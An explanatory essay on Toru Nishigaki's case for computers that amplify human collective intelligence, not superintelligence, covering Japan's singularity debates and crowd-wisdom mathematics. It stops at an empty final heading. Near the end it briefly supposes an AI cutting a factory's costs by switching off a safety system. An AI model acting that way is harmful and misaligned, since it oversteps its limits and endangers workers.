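# Toru Nishigaki's proposal for human collective intelligence in place of machine superintelligence

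## What does Nishigaki propose, and what is he arguing against?

Toru Nishigaki (西垣通, born 1948) is a Japanese information scholar, a former computer engineer and professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo. In 『集合知とは何か』 (What Is Collective Intelligence?, 2013) and in later books on artificial intelligence, he argues that computers should help people think together about humanity's hardest problems. He argues against the more famous idea that engineers will sooner or later build a machine far more intelligent than any person, and that humanity can then hand these problems over to it.

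His most direct statement about the machines comes in 『AI原論』 (AI Genron, roughly "Principles of AI", 2018). According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review, *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, the book ends by warning against easy faith in AI and recommending that engineers aim for an "Intelligence Amplifier", a machine that increases people's power to live. The power to live is broader than brainpower, and the phrase returns to the book's opening question of whether intelligence serves the practical purpose of staying alive or the theoretical purpose of reaching absolute and universal truth. Nishigaki's sympathies are with the practical purpose. A machine could in principle reach the truth before people do, but if the goal is living, it is much less clear what being overtaken would mean, since the lives in question are still ours.

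Nishigaki gives the best short account of the collective half of the proposal in a dialogue published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency in JST's *To the Future of People and Information Technology*. The dialogue describes his 2014 book on justice in internet society, whose subtitle includes the phrase "collective intelligence and new democracy". The aim is for people to settle, through dialogue, standards of justice, safety and profit that an algorithm can apply. They would weigh the good of the whole community (the utilitarian concern) against the basic rights of each member (the liberal one). Suppose a city has to choose a site for a waste plant. A program can add up costs and benefits for every possible site, but under Nishigaki's proposal people would decide through discussion how much the total may count against the few households next door. Nishigaki says the ideas of social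 science and public philosophy would then connect "in some way" with the decisions an AI makes, but much of the work of connecting them remains to be done.

### From mainframes to informatics

Nishigaki came to these views from inside the computer industry. After a degree in mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo, he joined Hitachi, where he worked on a mathematical model of a mainframe's operating system. In 1980 he was a visiting researcher at Stanford. AI was then in its second boom, and expert systems were in fashion. These programs were meant to stand in for a lawyer or a doctor by applying a specialist's knowledge. Stanford was also a centre for the study of science, technology and society, and Nishigaki told JST that this led him to look at his research from a social standpoint.

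Back in Japan, he worked for a while on the fifth-generation computer, the large Japanese AI project of the 1980s, and moved to a university late that decade. The author's note to Nishigaki's *AI人類学* (AI Anthropology, 2026) lists professorships at Meiji University, the University of Tokyo and Tokyo Keizai University. In 2000 he joined the founding staff of a Tokyo graduate school that aimed to combine the liberal arts with computer engineering. There he developed fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), a theory of information that starts from what has meaning for a living being.

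Nishigaki firmly believes that the 1980s effort failed in Japan because the engineers put in enormous technical work but hardly asked what AI meant or what it would do to society. He took part in that effort, and his judgement of it explains some of his coolness toward the next boom. He thinks the lesson applies, at least in part, to the systems of the 2010s. That is open to question, because those systems learned from data, while expert systems ran on knowledge that people wrote down for them. By Yamamoto's account, *AI Genron* holds that the third boom brought no fundamental change of paradigm. It made that claim in 2018, more than four years before conversational AI reached the general public.

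### Collective intelligence and intelligence amplification

Collective intelligence (集合知, shūgōchi) means knowledge or judgement that a group produces and that its members would not reach alone. According to Nielsen, in *"Collective Intelligence", by Pierre Levy*, the French philosopher Pierre Lévy gave the term its first extended treatment in the mid-1990s. Lévy meant an intelligence spread over everyone, constantly improving and coordinated in real time, that puts people's skills to use. Malone and Bernstein, in *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, define the term more broadly, to include families, armies, countries and companies, all of which at least sometimes act in ways that seem intelligent. They regard groups of people and computers connected by the internet as new, and Nishigaki's proposal is about these groups.

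The phrase "wisdom of crowds" refers to something much narrower, the effect in which combining many independent estimates gives a more accurate answer than most individuals give. This can happen when people guess a number without talking to each other, whereas the dialogue in Nishigaki's 2014 book depends on people answering one another.

Intelligence amplification, or IA, is the use of computers to strengthen human thinking. The idea is about as old as AI. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated problem-solving as selecting the right answer from a great many possible ones. He reasoned that a device that multiplied someone's power to select would multiply their intelligence, much as an engine multiplies muscle power. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours for "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) and found that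 about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and making figures comparable. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals, framed the questions and judged the results. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that a person's language, tools, methods and training form one system, and that designers should improve them together.

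These three were not early opponents of superintelligence. Ashby expected the amplifier to select better than the person who designed it, and that was its purpose. Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and offered the partnership as a long and productive interim. Nishigaki uses Ashby's phrase, "intelligence amplifier", but for him amplification should be the final goal. It is hard to tell how much he drew directly on the older authors. Yamamoto's chapter-by-chapter summary of *AI Genron* mentions none of them.

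### The machine he argues against

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The singularity hypothesis, which most people associate with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and transform society in ways we cannot foresee. In *AI Genron*, Nishigaki argues against Kurzweil by name. The routes he considers are reverse-engineering the brain, or working out its design and rebuilding it in a computer, and mind uploading, the transfer of an individual mind to a machine.

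He also considers a version that needs no artificial brain, in which many special-purpose AIs exchange information through the cloud and might together form a general intelligence beyond the human. Yamamoto reads Nishigaki as saying that this network is the closest thing to a strong AI (a machine with a mind like ours) that the future may hold. Like Nishigaki's own proposal, it relies on a collective, but one without people. He denies that it would surpass human intelligence either, because it would still be a machine running on rules that come from outside it, as no living thing does.

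Nishigaki argues against more than the forecast. *AI Genron* describes the singularity as a "new mystical story" for the large majority in a divided society who have little of its wealth, and warns that those who control the machines could pass off the output as an oracle. That worry does not depend on his claims about brains and computers.

### Web 2.0 and the promise of the crowd

Nishigaki entered two Japanese debates with these books, and the earlier one was about the web. "Web 2.0" was the mid-2000s name for websites whose content and rankings come from their users. The Japanese lecture notes *Webと集合知* (The Web and Collective Intelligence) date the concept to 2005 and summarize it as human effort and sharing. They suggest that human activity may be the most important resource on the web. Their examples include Wikipedia, Amazon-style recommendations, and Japanese services such as the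 video site Niconico, where viewers' comments help other people search for videos.

Google is the surprising entry, since most users think of it as a machine. The notes call it human-powered search in disguise, and show why with a toy web of three pages. Page X links to Y and to Z, Y links only to Z, and Z links only to X. Each page shares its score equally among the pages it links to. So X receives everything Z has, Y receives half of what X has, and Z receives the other half of X's score plus all of Y's:

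X = Z, Y = X/2, Z = X/2 + Y

If the scores add up to 1, then X and Z get 0.4 each and Y gets 0.2. The computer does the arithmetic, but the people who decided which pages were worth linking to supply the judgement. Nishigaki asks for a similar division of labour.

The enthusiasm extended to the United States, where UB Reporter's *'Wisdom of crowds' vs. knowledge of experts* (2008) called the phrase fashionable and listed several recent books in praise of group thinking, led by James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. The Japanese lecture notes also include a more sobering example. A shared dictionary for converting typed Japanese syllables into characters was not going very well. In principle, 1,000 users could write a dictionary of 100,000 words by contributing only 100 entries each, but this one had few users, many of them hobbyists. The notes raise the question of whether contributing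 gave people anything to boast about. People had had years to notice such problems by 2013, when Nishigaki's book on collective intelligence came out.

### The 2045 debate

In 2012 Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University published a popular book whose title translates as *The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humans*. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine, credits the book with starting serious popular discussion of the singularity in Japan and making "2045 Problem" a common phrase. Matsuda follows Kurzweil's timetable, with machines of human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

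Matsuda defines superintelligence as an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of all humanity, which is a much higher bar than surpassing the best individual minds. The definition leaves open what "combined" means, and this matters a great deal for Nishigaki. Eight billion people with good ways of pooling what they know would be harder for a machine to surpass than the same people if they never spoke to one another.

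In September 2015 more than 600 people came to a singularity summit in Tokyo, which the magazine *WIRED* Japan co-hosted with the economy ministry. Matsuda spoke there mostly about national survival. He put research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan at a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1 and said that if this went on, "Japan's defeat is certain". Motoaki Saito, whose company was working towards an exascale supercomputer, had called for triggering the singularity from Japan. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who led a group trying to build general AI modelled on the human brain, wanted an open community of experts to build it together, much as users create content on the web. This kept the Web 2.0 ideal of collaboration, but applied it to building a machine meant to overtake the crowd that made it. Nishigaki wants machines to help the crowd instead.

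Many people in Japan doubted the story at the time. In Hitachi Hyoron (2016), the technical journal of Nishigaki's old employer, the data strategist Kazuto Ataka complained of fear and overconfidence about AI based on little understanding, and suspected that the national fondness for robot anime was partly to blame. Hitachi's Kazuo Yano replied that the worst mistake was to imagine humans fighting AI, when the real contest was between people who learn only from their own experience and people who use computers to learn from all the data they can get. This sounds like amplification, and it shows that one could hold such a view without Nishigaki's philosophy. Despite his complaint, Ataka thought it nearly certain that machines would automate every kind of information-processing work, at tens of thousands of times human speed.

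The public mood was mixed, much as Ataka described. In *AIをどう見るか* (How Do We See AI?), a paper from the think tank NIRA, Kumon and Hagi (2016) found both great hopes for deep learning, the method in which many-layered networks learn patterns from data, and a fear that it would take over intellectual work. In an interview from the same period, *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* (Discern the True Potential of AI), Hitachi introduced Nishigaki as someone who looked coolly at the frenzy.

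Nishigaki takes a cool view of the forecasts, but his objection to superintelligence doesn't stop him from worrying about AI. He told JST that arguments over the singularity go wrong unless people ask where each speaker stands, since values depend on social position and culture. Matsuda's talk, with its investment ratios, is a fair example. In the same conversation with JST, Nishigaki said he feared that AI, if left alone, could advance until it was completely out of control. He wanted the engineers who build it to think this through from the inside, because he thought writers and artists who voice their anxiety are only venting.

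### The books

The titles that matter most for the proposal are these:

- **2013:** 『集合知とは何か』 (What Is Collective Intelligence?).
- **2014:** 『ネット社会の「正義」とは何か』 (What Is "Justice" in Internet Society?), on collective intelligence and democracy.
- **March 2015:** *ユーザーがつくる知のかたち* (The Shape of Knowledge That Users Make), a volume he supervised, with the subtitle "The Deepening of Collective Intelligence".
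- **2018:** 『AI原論』 (AI Genron), with the subtitle "The Rule of God and Human Freedom".
- **May 2026:** 『AI人類学』 (AI Anthropology), on ethics in the age of generative AI.

The 2013 book came out before the deep-learning boom had reached the Japanese public, two years before the Tokyo summit and three years before Google's AlphaGo program made headlines for playing Go. Its main subject is what people can know together. Nishigaki expanded his case against superintelligence in the later books, as the idea became more prominent, and *AI Genron* is the first on this list to give that case a full philosophical treatment.

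*AI人類学* extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its first chapter, on the arrival of the "brain-type computer", discusses them alongside the singularity hypothesis, and the second is about why Japan lost out in digital technology. The publisher's review, Miyamoto's *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか* (Will Generative AI Bring Us Happiness?), presents the book as a "third way" between simply affirming and rejecting AI, for readers who can no longer live without AI.

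## When does a crowd know more than its members?

In November 2012, the year before 『集合知とは何か』 came out, Nishigaki gave a talk called "Information and Mind" at a seminar of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. In his slides, he describes collective intelligence as a bottom-up way of making knowledge and cites as evidence Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, whose Japanese title means roughly "Everyone's Opinion Is Surprisingly Right".

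Web 2.0 comes up near the start of the talk, but only as a cause of the "flood of information" that began once everybody could publish. Many Japanese engineers had been more enthusiastic about it. In *KM 再考* (Rethinking Knowledge Management), Shimazu and Koike (2006) review the seven features that the American publisher Tim O'Reilly ascribed to Web 2.0, including the use of collective intelligence, with Wikipedia and blogs as examples. The two NEC engineers wanted companies to copy this approach because the older method, in which employees wrote down what they knew for a central database, tended to fail. Contributing was extra work for little reward, and as entries became outdated, readers left and the remaining contributors lost motivation.

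Wikipedia's contributors each add something the others lack, and they correct one another. Both crowd examples in Nishigaki's talk are instead of the narrower, wisdom-of-crowds kind, in which everyone answers the same question.

### The ox and the quiz

In one example, visitors to a livestock fair guess the weight of an ox, and their average comes within a pound of the truth. The other is a quiz, and it shows how a crowd can find an answer that few of its members know. Suppose 100 people in a studio face a question with four possible answers. Ten of them know the right one. Another 25 can narrow it down to two, 25 more can narrow it down to three, and the last 40 have no idea. If everyone who is unsure picks at random from the options they have left, the right answer gets

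10 + 25/2 + 25/3 + 40/4 = 40.8 votes

The three wrong answers split the remaining votes, with about 19.7 each. The right answer wins by two to one, although only one person in ten knew it.

This works only if the people who don't know the answer have no shared bias. If one wrong answer sounds plausible enough that 22 of these 40 people choose it, and everyone else guesses as before, it gets 36.2 votes against 35.3 for the right answer, and the crowd is wrong.

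The studio resembles the one in *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where contestants can poll the audience or phone a friend. Surowiecki cites the audience's better record as evidence for the wisdom of crowds. In the comments on Kottke's *Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), a blog post about Surowiecki's book, one reader objected that contestants save the friend for hard intellectual questions and ask the audience about pop trivia. Another replied that many contestants have only one lifeline left and can't choose. The objection seems fair, but the show's totals alone can't confirm or refute it.

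### What averaging does

The jelly-bean experiment avoids that problem because everyone estimates the same quantity. The coaching firm Coach A retells it from Surowiecki's book in a 2019 newsletter. The economist Jack Treynor had 56 students guess how many beans were in a jar. The jar held 850, and the average guess was 871, about 2.5 percent too high but closer than the students' individual guesses generally were.

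Surowiecki's explanation, which Kottke quotes, is that every guess contains some information and some error. In a large and varied enough group the errors cancel, and the information is left over. The American social scientist Scott Page gave the exact version, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individual guesses − variance of the guesses

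The variance is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average, so it measures how much people disagree. The equation follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, the distance from their guess to the group's average and the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts gives their two squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across the group because the distances above the group's average exactly balance the distances below it.

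Here are three groups of four people guessing a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70, 90, 120, 140 | 105 | 750 | 725 | 25 |
| 120, 125, 130, 145 | 130 | 987.5 | 87.5 | 900 |
| 90, 110, 150, 170 | 130 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 900 |

People in the group that starts with 70 miss by 10 to 40, but on both sides of the truth, so their average misses by only 5. In the group that starts with 120, everyone guesses too high, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. Two of its members do better alone than the group does. In the bottom row, the average is the same but the variance of the guesses is more than ten times as high. The group still does no better, because its members' guesses are worse by exactly the same amount.

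According to the theorem, more diversity makes a crowd more accurate only if the individuals don't get less accurate in the process, a condition people often overlook. The theorem is pure arithmetic. It holds for any list of numbers, even bad guesses, and guarantees only that the average does at least as well as a typical member (in squared error). The cover of Surowiecki's book makes the much stronger claim that large groups are "smarter than an elite few, no matter how brilliant".

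Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is the classic result for questions with two possible answers. If each of 101 voters has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Scholars still disagree about which case a real electorate resembles. In *The Wisdom of Crowds*, a review of the scholarly collection *Collective Wisdom*, Roussin (2014) describes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that voters are systematically mistaken about economics and that experts should decide economic policy. If Caplan is right, voters share the same mistakes, and adding more voters won't help. The political theorist Hélène Landemore answers that a large electorate brings in more ways of seeing a problem. That is a good answer where people's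 mistakes differ, but it doesn't address Caplan's claim that they are shared.

### Guessing apart and deciding together

The arithmetic helps explain Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd, which Kottke lists as diversity, independence, decentralization and aggregation. People are less likely to make the same mistake if they are diverse or draw on their own local knowledge, which is what decentralization means here. Independence stops one person's mistake from spreading to the rest. Aggregation combines the separate answers into one. Kottke thinks it is the trickiest condition because there are many ways to do it and not all of them suit a given problem.

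Independence matters most for Nishigaki's proposal because he wants people to talk, which can make their judgments less independent. The best-known experiment on this appears in Jan Lorenz and colleagues' 2011 paper, *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. In it, 144 students in Zurich answered each factual question five times, and only some saw other people's answers between rounds. Among those who did, guesses converged and confidence rose, but the group's accuracy did not improve substantially.

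Social influence does not always make a crowd less accurate, and its effect depends a lot on who listens to whom. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported in 2017 that online groups could improve their average guess by seeing one another's guesses, provided that everyone had the same number of contacts. The people who were furthest off tended to revise the most. When one person was visible to everybody, the group moved towards that person's guess, whether or not this improved its accuracy.

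Review sites lack this balance because everyone sees the earlier ratings. Coach A, citing a book by the network scientist Albert-László Barabási, reports that Dashun Wang analysed 28 million Amazon reviews and found that social influence heavily distorted the star ratings. Someone who would have given three stars sees a column of fives and gives four. Roussin also complains that Amazon's recommendations exist to sell products, not to help readers find out which books are good. Bettors in prediction markets can see the current price, yet according to the same review, these markets beat opinion polls and individual experts fairly often. Unlike reviewers, bettors have a reason to go against the crowd when they think it is wrong.

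A Japanese classroom study compares averaging with face-to-face decisions. Yoshiko Arima, a social psychologist, showed students ten pictures of random dots for ten seconds each and had them write down how many dots they saw. The students then split into groups of four and agreed on a number for each picture. Arima ran the exercise in 14 classes over seven years and describes two of those classes in *集合知予備実験結果報告* (Report on Preliminary Collective Intelligence Experiments). Each score is the sum of the squared errors on the ten pictures, so lower is better.

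In the April 2012 class of 32 students, the class average scored 2,205 (lower is better), beating the best student (3,082) and the best small group (3,137). In the September 2014 class of 31 students, the class average scored 4,315, worse than both the best student (2,155) and the best group (2,414). In both classes, the groups' decisions were generally worse than the class average.

Page's theorem shows where the difference came from. Variance cancelled 93.4 percent of the average individual error in the 2012 class and 86.1 percent in the 2014 class. Working backwards, the average individual error was about 33,600 in 2012 and 31,000 in 2014. The typical student was therefore slightly better in 2014, but the class average was worse because the students' errors were more alike.

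Removing the wildest guessers can make a class's average better or worse. Removing three of them improved the 2012 average from 2,205 to 1,016, but removing two worsened the 2014 average from 4,315 to 6,609. Those two students' guesses were far off, but on balance they must have pulled the class average towards the truth.

Two classes can't show how often a crowd beats its best member, and the comparison is a demanding one, because nobody knows who the best student is until the answers are checked. The result for the small groups fits older research better. Arima summarizes decades of social psychology as finding that groups do better than their average member and worse than their best one. For tasks without value judgements, Arima concludes, there is no point in having a small group decide when one can average the answers of a larger number of people. This counts against the hope that discussion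 will improve factual estimates, though counting dots gives people very little to discuss, since nobody in the room had a reason or a piece of evidence that the others lacked.

### A simulated society

Dot-counting also leaves out time. A real organization has to notice when a choice that used to be right no longer is. Asaki Nishikawa, who worked at the same University of Tokyo graduate school as Nishigaki and cites his informatics, built a computer model of this problem in *Design Framework for Organizations Confronting Uncertain Environments*. One of Nishikawa's examples is how long a video rental shop remains a good business once people can stream films.

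The model reduces the problem to two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A simulated society pulls one of them 1,000 times, and halfway through the two machines swap their chances. The society has 10 "elite" agents, who judge a machine by its past success rate, which is accurate but slow to change. It also has 1,000 "mass" agents, who count a failure of one machine as a point in favour of the other, which makes them quicker but more error-prone. Each agent has a random bias. One might value a win on machine A a hundred times as much as a win on B. Agents choose partly at random, and in some versions they then switch to whatever most of their neighbours chose. A formula combines the two groups' votes, using weights that shift with experience.

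Despite this noise, when one machine paid out 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the societies did better on average than single agents using the same methods. The advantage shrank at 70 against 30 and roughly vanished at 60 against 40. Societies whose agents listened to their neighbours did better than those whose agents decided alone, and an uneven network, in which a few agents have very many contacts, worked best. But the results varied enormously from run to run, because some societies never moved on from the old choice.

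Nishikawa then made a simple change, letting old memories fade by one percent at each step. Two of the single-agent methods improved dramatically, while the societies improved by only about 20 percent, and the best single agents overtook them. Nishikawa calls this result disappointing, given how much more computation a society needs.

The random biases are the part of the model closest to Nishigaki's concerns. Nishikawa links them to the idea that nobody can fully know what an outcome is worth to someone else. The agents see their neighbours' choices but not their biases or memories. The model can't show that this makes a society sturdier, because there is no version for comparison in which agents can see one another's biases and memories. The formula for the weights also uses an unbiased record of what happened, which no real society has. Nishikawa admits that dividing people into a careful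 elite and a hasty mass is a very strong assumption. The model does show that agents with badly skewed private values can sometimes choose well together, and that letting them influence one another doesn't necessarily prevent this.

### Questions without a right answer

One of the two slot machines is always better, whatever the agents think, so the question of which to play has a correct answer. At the end of his slide about the ox and the quiz, Nishigaki warns that the effect of collective intelligence is "unknown" for questions that have no correct answer.

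Page's theorem defines each error as a distance from the true value, so it applies only to questions that have one. A city can average its residents' estimates of how many lorries a new waste plant will bring each day, then check the result by counting the lorries. It can also average their views on how much noise the nearest households should put up with. That average may be a reasonable compromise, but it isn't an estimate of anything, so a larger sample won't make it more correct.

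Agreement doesn't help much either in judging whether a crowd is right. Arima mentions conformity experiments in the style of Muzafer Sherif, in which people's judgements converged even though the question had no right answer. A group can settle on a shared number because its members heard each other.

Even voting gets harder when a decision depends on several judgements, a problem the philosopher Christian List discusses in the collection Roussin reviews. Suppose three councillors agree to build the plant only if the site is safe and the city needs it. Aoki thinks both are true. Baba thinks the site is safe but the plant unnecessary. Chiba thinks the plant is necessary but the site unsafe. Two of the three think the site is safe and two think the city needs the plant, but two vote against building it. The council has to choose between the majority views on safety and need and the majority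 vote on the plant itself, and counting votes can't settle which to follow.

Nishigaki's proposal starts from what he calls subjective knowledge. In the 2012 talk, he contrasts it with the twentieth-century faith in objective knowledge and logic, which he associates with Frege, Russell, Wittgenstein and the idea that thinking is the mechanical handling of symbols. Subjective knowledge includes pain, emotion and skills that nobody can fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. Following Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he adds that scientific knowledge also begins with one person's experience. In his account, the role of collective intelligence is to turn subjective knowledge into objective knowledge, or to move from first-person to third-person descriptions.

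An average does this only in a thin sense, because it takes a number from each person and drops whatever lay behind it. If a resident rates the plant two out of ten because her son has asthma, the average includes her rating but not the reason for it. Arima similarly worries that people who read only the pooled result will see the lowest common denominator of everyone's views, so that a method meant to dilute bias will amplify the majority's bias. The talk contains no procedure for getting from first-person to third-person descriptions. The dialogue about justice and safety in Nishigaki's 2014 book seems to be his attempt at one, since in a dialogue the resident can explain her rating and other people can change their minds about the harm the plant would do.

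But once she has spoken, the others are no longer independent of her. The order in which people think and talk may reduce the damage. In a newsletter, Coach A describes an exercise by the business designer Hideshi Hamaguchi, in which three teams of seven had an hour to make something original out of building blocks. One team collaborated throughout. Another worked separately for 40 minutes and then together for 20. The third worked separately for 20 minutes, spent 20 presenting their ideas and then working alone again, and collaborated for the last 20. The participants voted for the best work by a team other than their own, and the third team won. Hamaguchi says the same pattern has come out far ahead in several repetitions around the world. This is an anecdote, and making something out of blocks is very different from deciding about a waste plant, but a city could easily try the method.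 Residents could write down their estimates and objections before the first meeting, hear everyone else's, and go home to think again before deciding anything together.

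## Why does he want computers to amplify human intelligence and not to surpass it?

A city could run that procedure with paper and envelopes. Nishigaki wants computers to help, but he doesn't want them to take over the thinking, and he gives most of his reasons in *AI Genron*. Going by Yamamoto's summary, with some help from Nishigaki's other writings, the book's argument comes down to six steps:

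1. A living thing makes and changes its own rules of operation. A machine runs on rules that come from outside it.
2. Meaning exists only for a living thing, which has to survive. A machine handles data without meaning.
3. A machine's output depends on past data, while a living thing can cope with a situation that has no precedent.
4. So neither copying the human mind nor linking many AIs together opens a path to absolute knowledge beyond the human.
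5. A machine can't be responsible for anything, and once its decisions mix with people's, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible.
6. Engineers should therefore build machines that increase people's own power to live.

The claim about knowledge beyond the human is the weakest of these. The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on it and is much stronger.

### Living things and machines

For Nishigaki, an autonomous system changes its own rules as it adapts to its surroundings. Its meta-rule, the rule for changing the rules, also changes in ways that nobody outside can observe or predict. He calls living things "closed" for this reason. Machines are heteronomous, because their rules come from outside, and "open", because an observer can in principle inspect everything about how they run.

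A thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 degrees follows the installer's rule. A learning thermostat raises that temperature after the household has turned it up for a few weeks, but a programmer wrote the method by which its rule changes. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, again by a method that engineers chose. A person who feels cold might put on a jumper, leave the heating off to save money, or decide that the cold is good for them, and what they did last winter doesn't reliably predict which they will do.

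Engineers often mean something else by autonomy. Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, writing in the communications ministry's policy journal, describes a shift from AI as a tool to "autonomous general-purpose AI", which understands its situation and chooses suitable actions without detailed instructions. Kurihara adds that such a system needs a purpose. Nishigaki would call the system heteronomous if a developer supplied that purpose, however long it ran unattended. The two views don't contradict each other, because they use the same word for different properties.

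Much of the argument depends on the phrase "in principle". Nishigaki accepts that inspecting an AI is hard in practice. As AI systems design more of their successors' training, fewer of the rules will come directly from people. A critic can also say that a brain is a physical object, which an observer could in principle inspect too. Nishigaki answers that the observer would miss something, because brain science is a view of the mind from outside and captures only one side of it. He takes this from neocybernetics, a family of theories about how a living thing builds up a world as it acts, observed from inside that living thing. Anyone who thinks a complete physical description would leave nothing out will disagree with him, and no test of an AI's abilities can settle the question.

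### Information and meaning

Fundamental informatics builds on this internal view. In *基礎情報学の射程*, a paper on the theory's scope, Nishigaki recalls asking graduate students what information is and how to measure it, and getting confused answers. He wonders whether it is a contradiction to say that a thick book contained little information.

The standard engineering measure of information, from the American mathematician Claude Shannon, depends only on how improbable a message is. News of an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss gives 1 bit and a card drawn from a full pack gives about 5.7, regardless of what is at stake. By this measure, a thick book can contain millions of bits and still contain nothing that matters to its reader. "Information" also has a second sense, which is about what matters to someone, and Nishigaki thinks that sense comes first.

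Nishigaki's theory distinguishes life, social and mechanical information, a distinction Seiichiro Sakurai (2025) explains to a university audience in *社会情報学とELSI* (Social Informatics and ELSI, the ethical, legal and social issues of technology). Life information is whatever matters to a living thing, such as the smell of smoke. It becomes social information when people put it into shared signs, as when they shout "Fire!" Mechanical information is the signs alone, such as the bytes of a text message, which a phone can copy and forward even though nothing matters to it.

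*AI Genron* applies this to a Google experiment that people took as evidence that an AI had learned the concept of a cat by itself. Nishigaki replies that the network had sorted pictures by their patterns, and that its grouping happened to match ours. Concepts can depend on more than looks. For example, Japanese supermarkets sell farmed yellowtail as *hamachi* and wild yellowtail as *buri*, and shoppers care about the difference.

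This was a fair point about image recognition, but it is weaker against a language model, which can explain the two names because it has learned from text by people who buy and cook the fish. Nishigaki discusses such models in 『デジタル社会の罠』 (The Trap of Digital Society, 2023). In a passage that Sakurai quotes, he says that language rests on meaning created by bodily action, while generative AI only manipulates data at high speed. He calls the slogan that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human-level ability at every kind of mental work) is now in sight "a malicious illusion" that serves efficient exploitation.

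Nishigaki may be right that the word *buri* means nothing to the model. But a shopper who asks it which fish to buy can still get a correct answer. His argument about meaning concerns what happens inside the machine, and it takes a further argument to show that this limits what the machine can do.

### Past data and new situations

Nishigaki finds that argument in the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who distinguishes potentiality from virtuality. Potentiality covers outcomes on a list that is complete from the start. When a die is rolled, for example, the result is unknown but must be one of six known possibilities. Virtuality means that the list is incomplete, so time can bring about an event, or even a law of nature, that was never on it. Nishigaki's example is the origin of life.

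According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki associates machines with potentiality because they calculate answers from probability models of past data. A living thing tries to survive in a situation it has never met before, in time that doesn't repeat. An AI that runs on algorithms lacks virtuality, and he concludes that in that sense it will not surpass people.

Nishigaki accepts only part of Meillassoux's philosophy. Meillassoux thinks mathematics can describe the world as it is without us, but Nishigaki treats even statements about the time before life as scientific hypotheses, "stories about the world" that most scientists currently believe and may later correct. If all knowledge belongs to some living point of view, a superintelligence cannot attain knowledge that is independent of every point of view.

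This underlies his charge that Kurzweil's project contradicts itself. Kurzweil hopes to reach absolute knowledge by imitating the human brain, but human brains are imperfect, so a faithful copy would be imperfect too. The objection works against the idea that copying is enough for perfection, but not against a copy that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Few definitions of superintelligence require absolute knowledge, and even Matsuda's threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity, is finite.

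Nishigaki's case against the network of cloud AIs is more cautious. He says that people write the description of how the network operates, so there is no guarantee that it will reach absolute knowledge or surpass human intelligence in the true sense, but this argument does not rule out either.

### Theorems as a test

Mathematics is a good test of the claim, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what found it. In March 2025 the newspaper Nikkei wrote, in a passage Sakurai quotes, that AI models could not yet produce new theorems as professional mathematicians do. That described the models of the time and doesn't imply that later ones can't. Kurihara thinks AI itself may eventually make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Suppose that a large collection of AI agents proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and that a computer checks every step.

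If Nishigaki's claim means that machines can't discover important truths that no person knows, a proof like that would refute it. It wouldn't help to reply that people wrote the code, because they wouldn't have known the answer either. A program can follow rules that come from outside it and still outperform the people who wrote them, as chess programs have done for decades.

The claims about meaning and autonomy would be about as plausible as before. Nobody would have to suppose that the theorem mattered to the agents. People would have posed the problem and set the rules for checking a proof.

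Nishigaki's latest book, *AI人類学*, seems to focus on ethics rather than collective intelligence. Its subtitle means roughly "Trans-ethics for the Age of Generative AI". According to the national library's summary, the book asks whether the explosive spread of chatbots will make humanity happy, and the publisher's description says that there is no going back. Neither mentions collective intelligence. These descriptions are weak evidence about the contents of a 221-page book, but they suggest that it is at least being marketed as a book about ethics.

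His best reply on theorems would use the distinction between potentiality and virtuality, though he has not made this argument himself. The axioms and rules of inference determine which proofs are valid, so a computer could in principle list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, test each one, and eventually find any proof that exists. With 100 symbols there are already 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, so finding a long proof is an extraordinary feat. But the agents would still have found an item on a list that was complete from the start, as if they had rolled a die with an enormous number of faces. On this reading, a heteronomous system should do best in mathematics, because the rules there are explicit and come from outside.

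The reply is consistent with what he wrote in 2018, but it greatly weakens his argument. Human mathematicians search the same list, and nobody values their theorems less for it. Many practical problems have a similar structure. A molecule that blocks a virus is one item in a vast set of possible molecules, and its lack of virtuality would not matter to a patient. If machines can surpass people at all such problems, he can no longer argue for stopping at amplification on the grounds that machines cannot surpass us. The reply defends his position mainly where people haven't agreed on what would count as a solution, as with the waste plant.

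Sakurai quotes Nishigaki at length but still expects both AGI and superintelligence soon, though without a self or free will. This seems a more natural way to separate the two issues. Sakurai then infers that people can keep AI's ethical and social problems under control for the time being, which doesn't follow. A program told to cut a factory's costs might switch off an expensive safety system without having a self. Nishigaki doesn't draw Sakurai's conclusion from his own theory, and he told JST that he feared AI running out of control.

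### Who is responsible?

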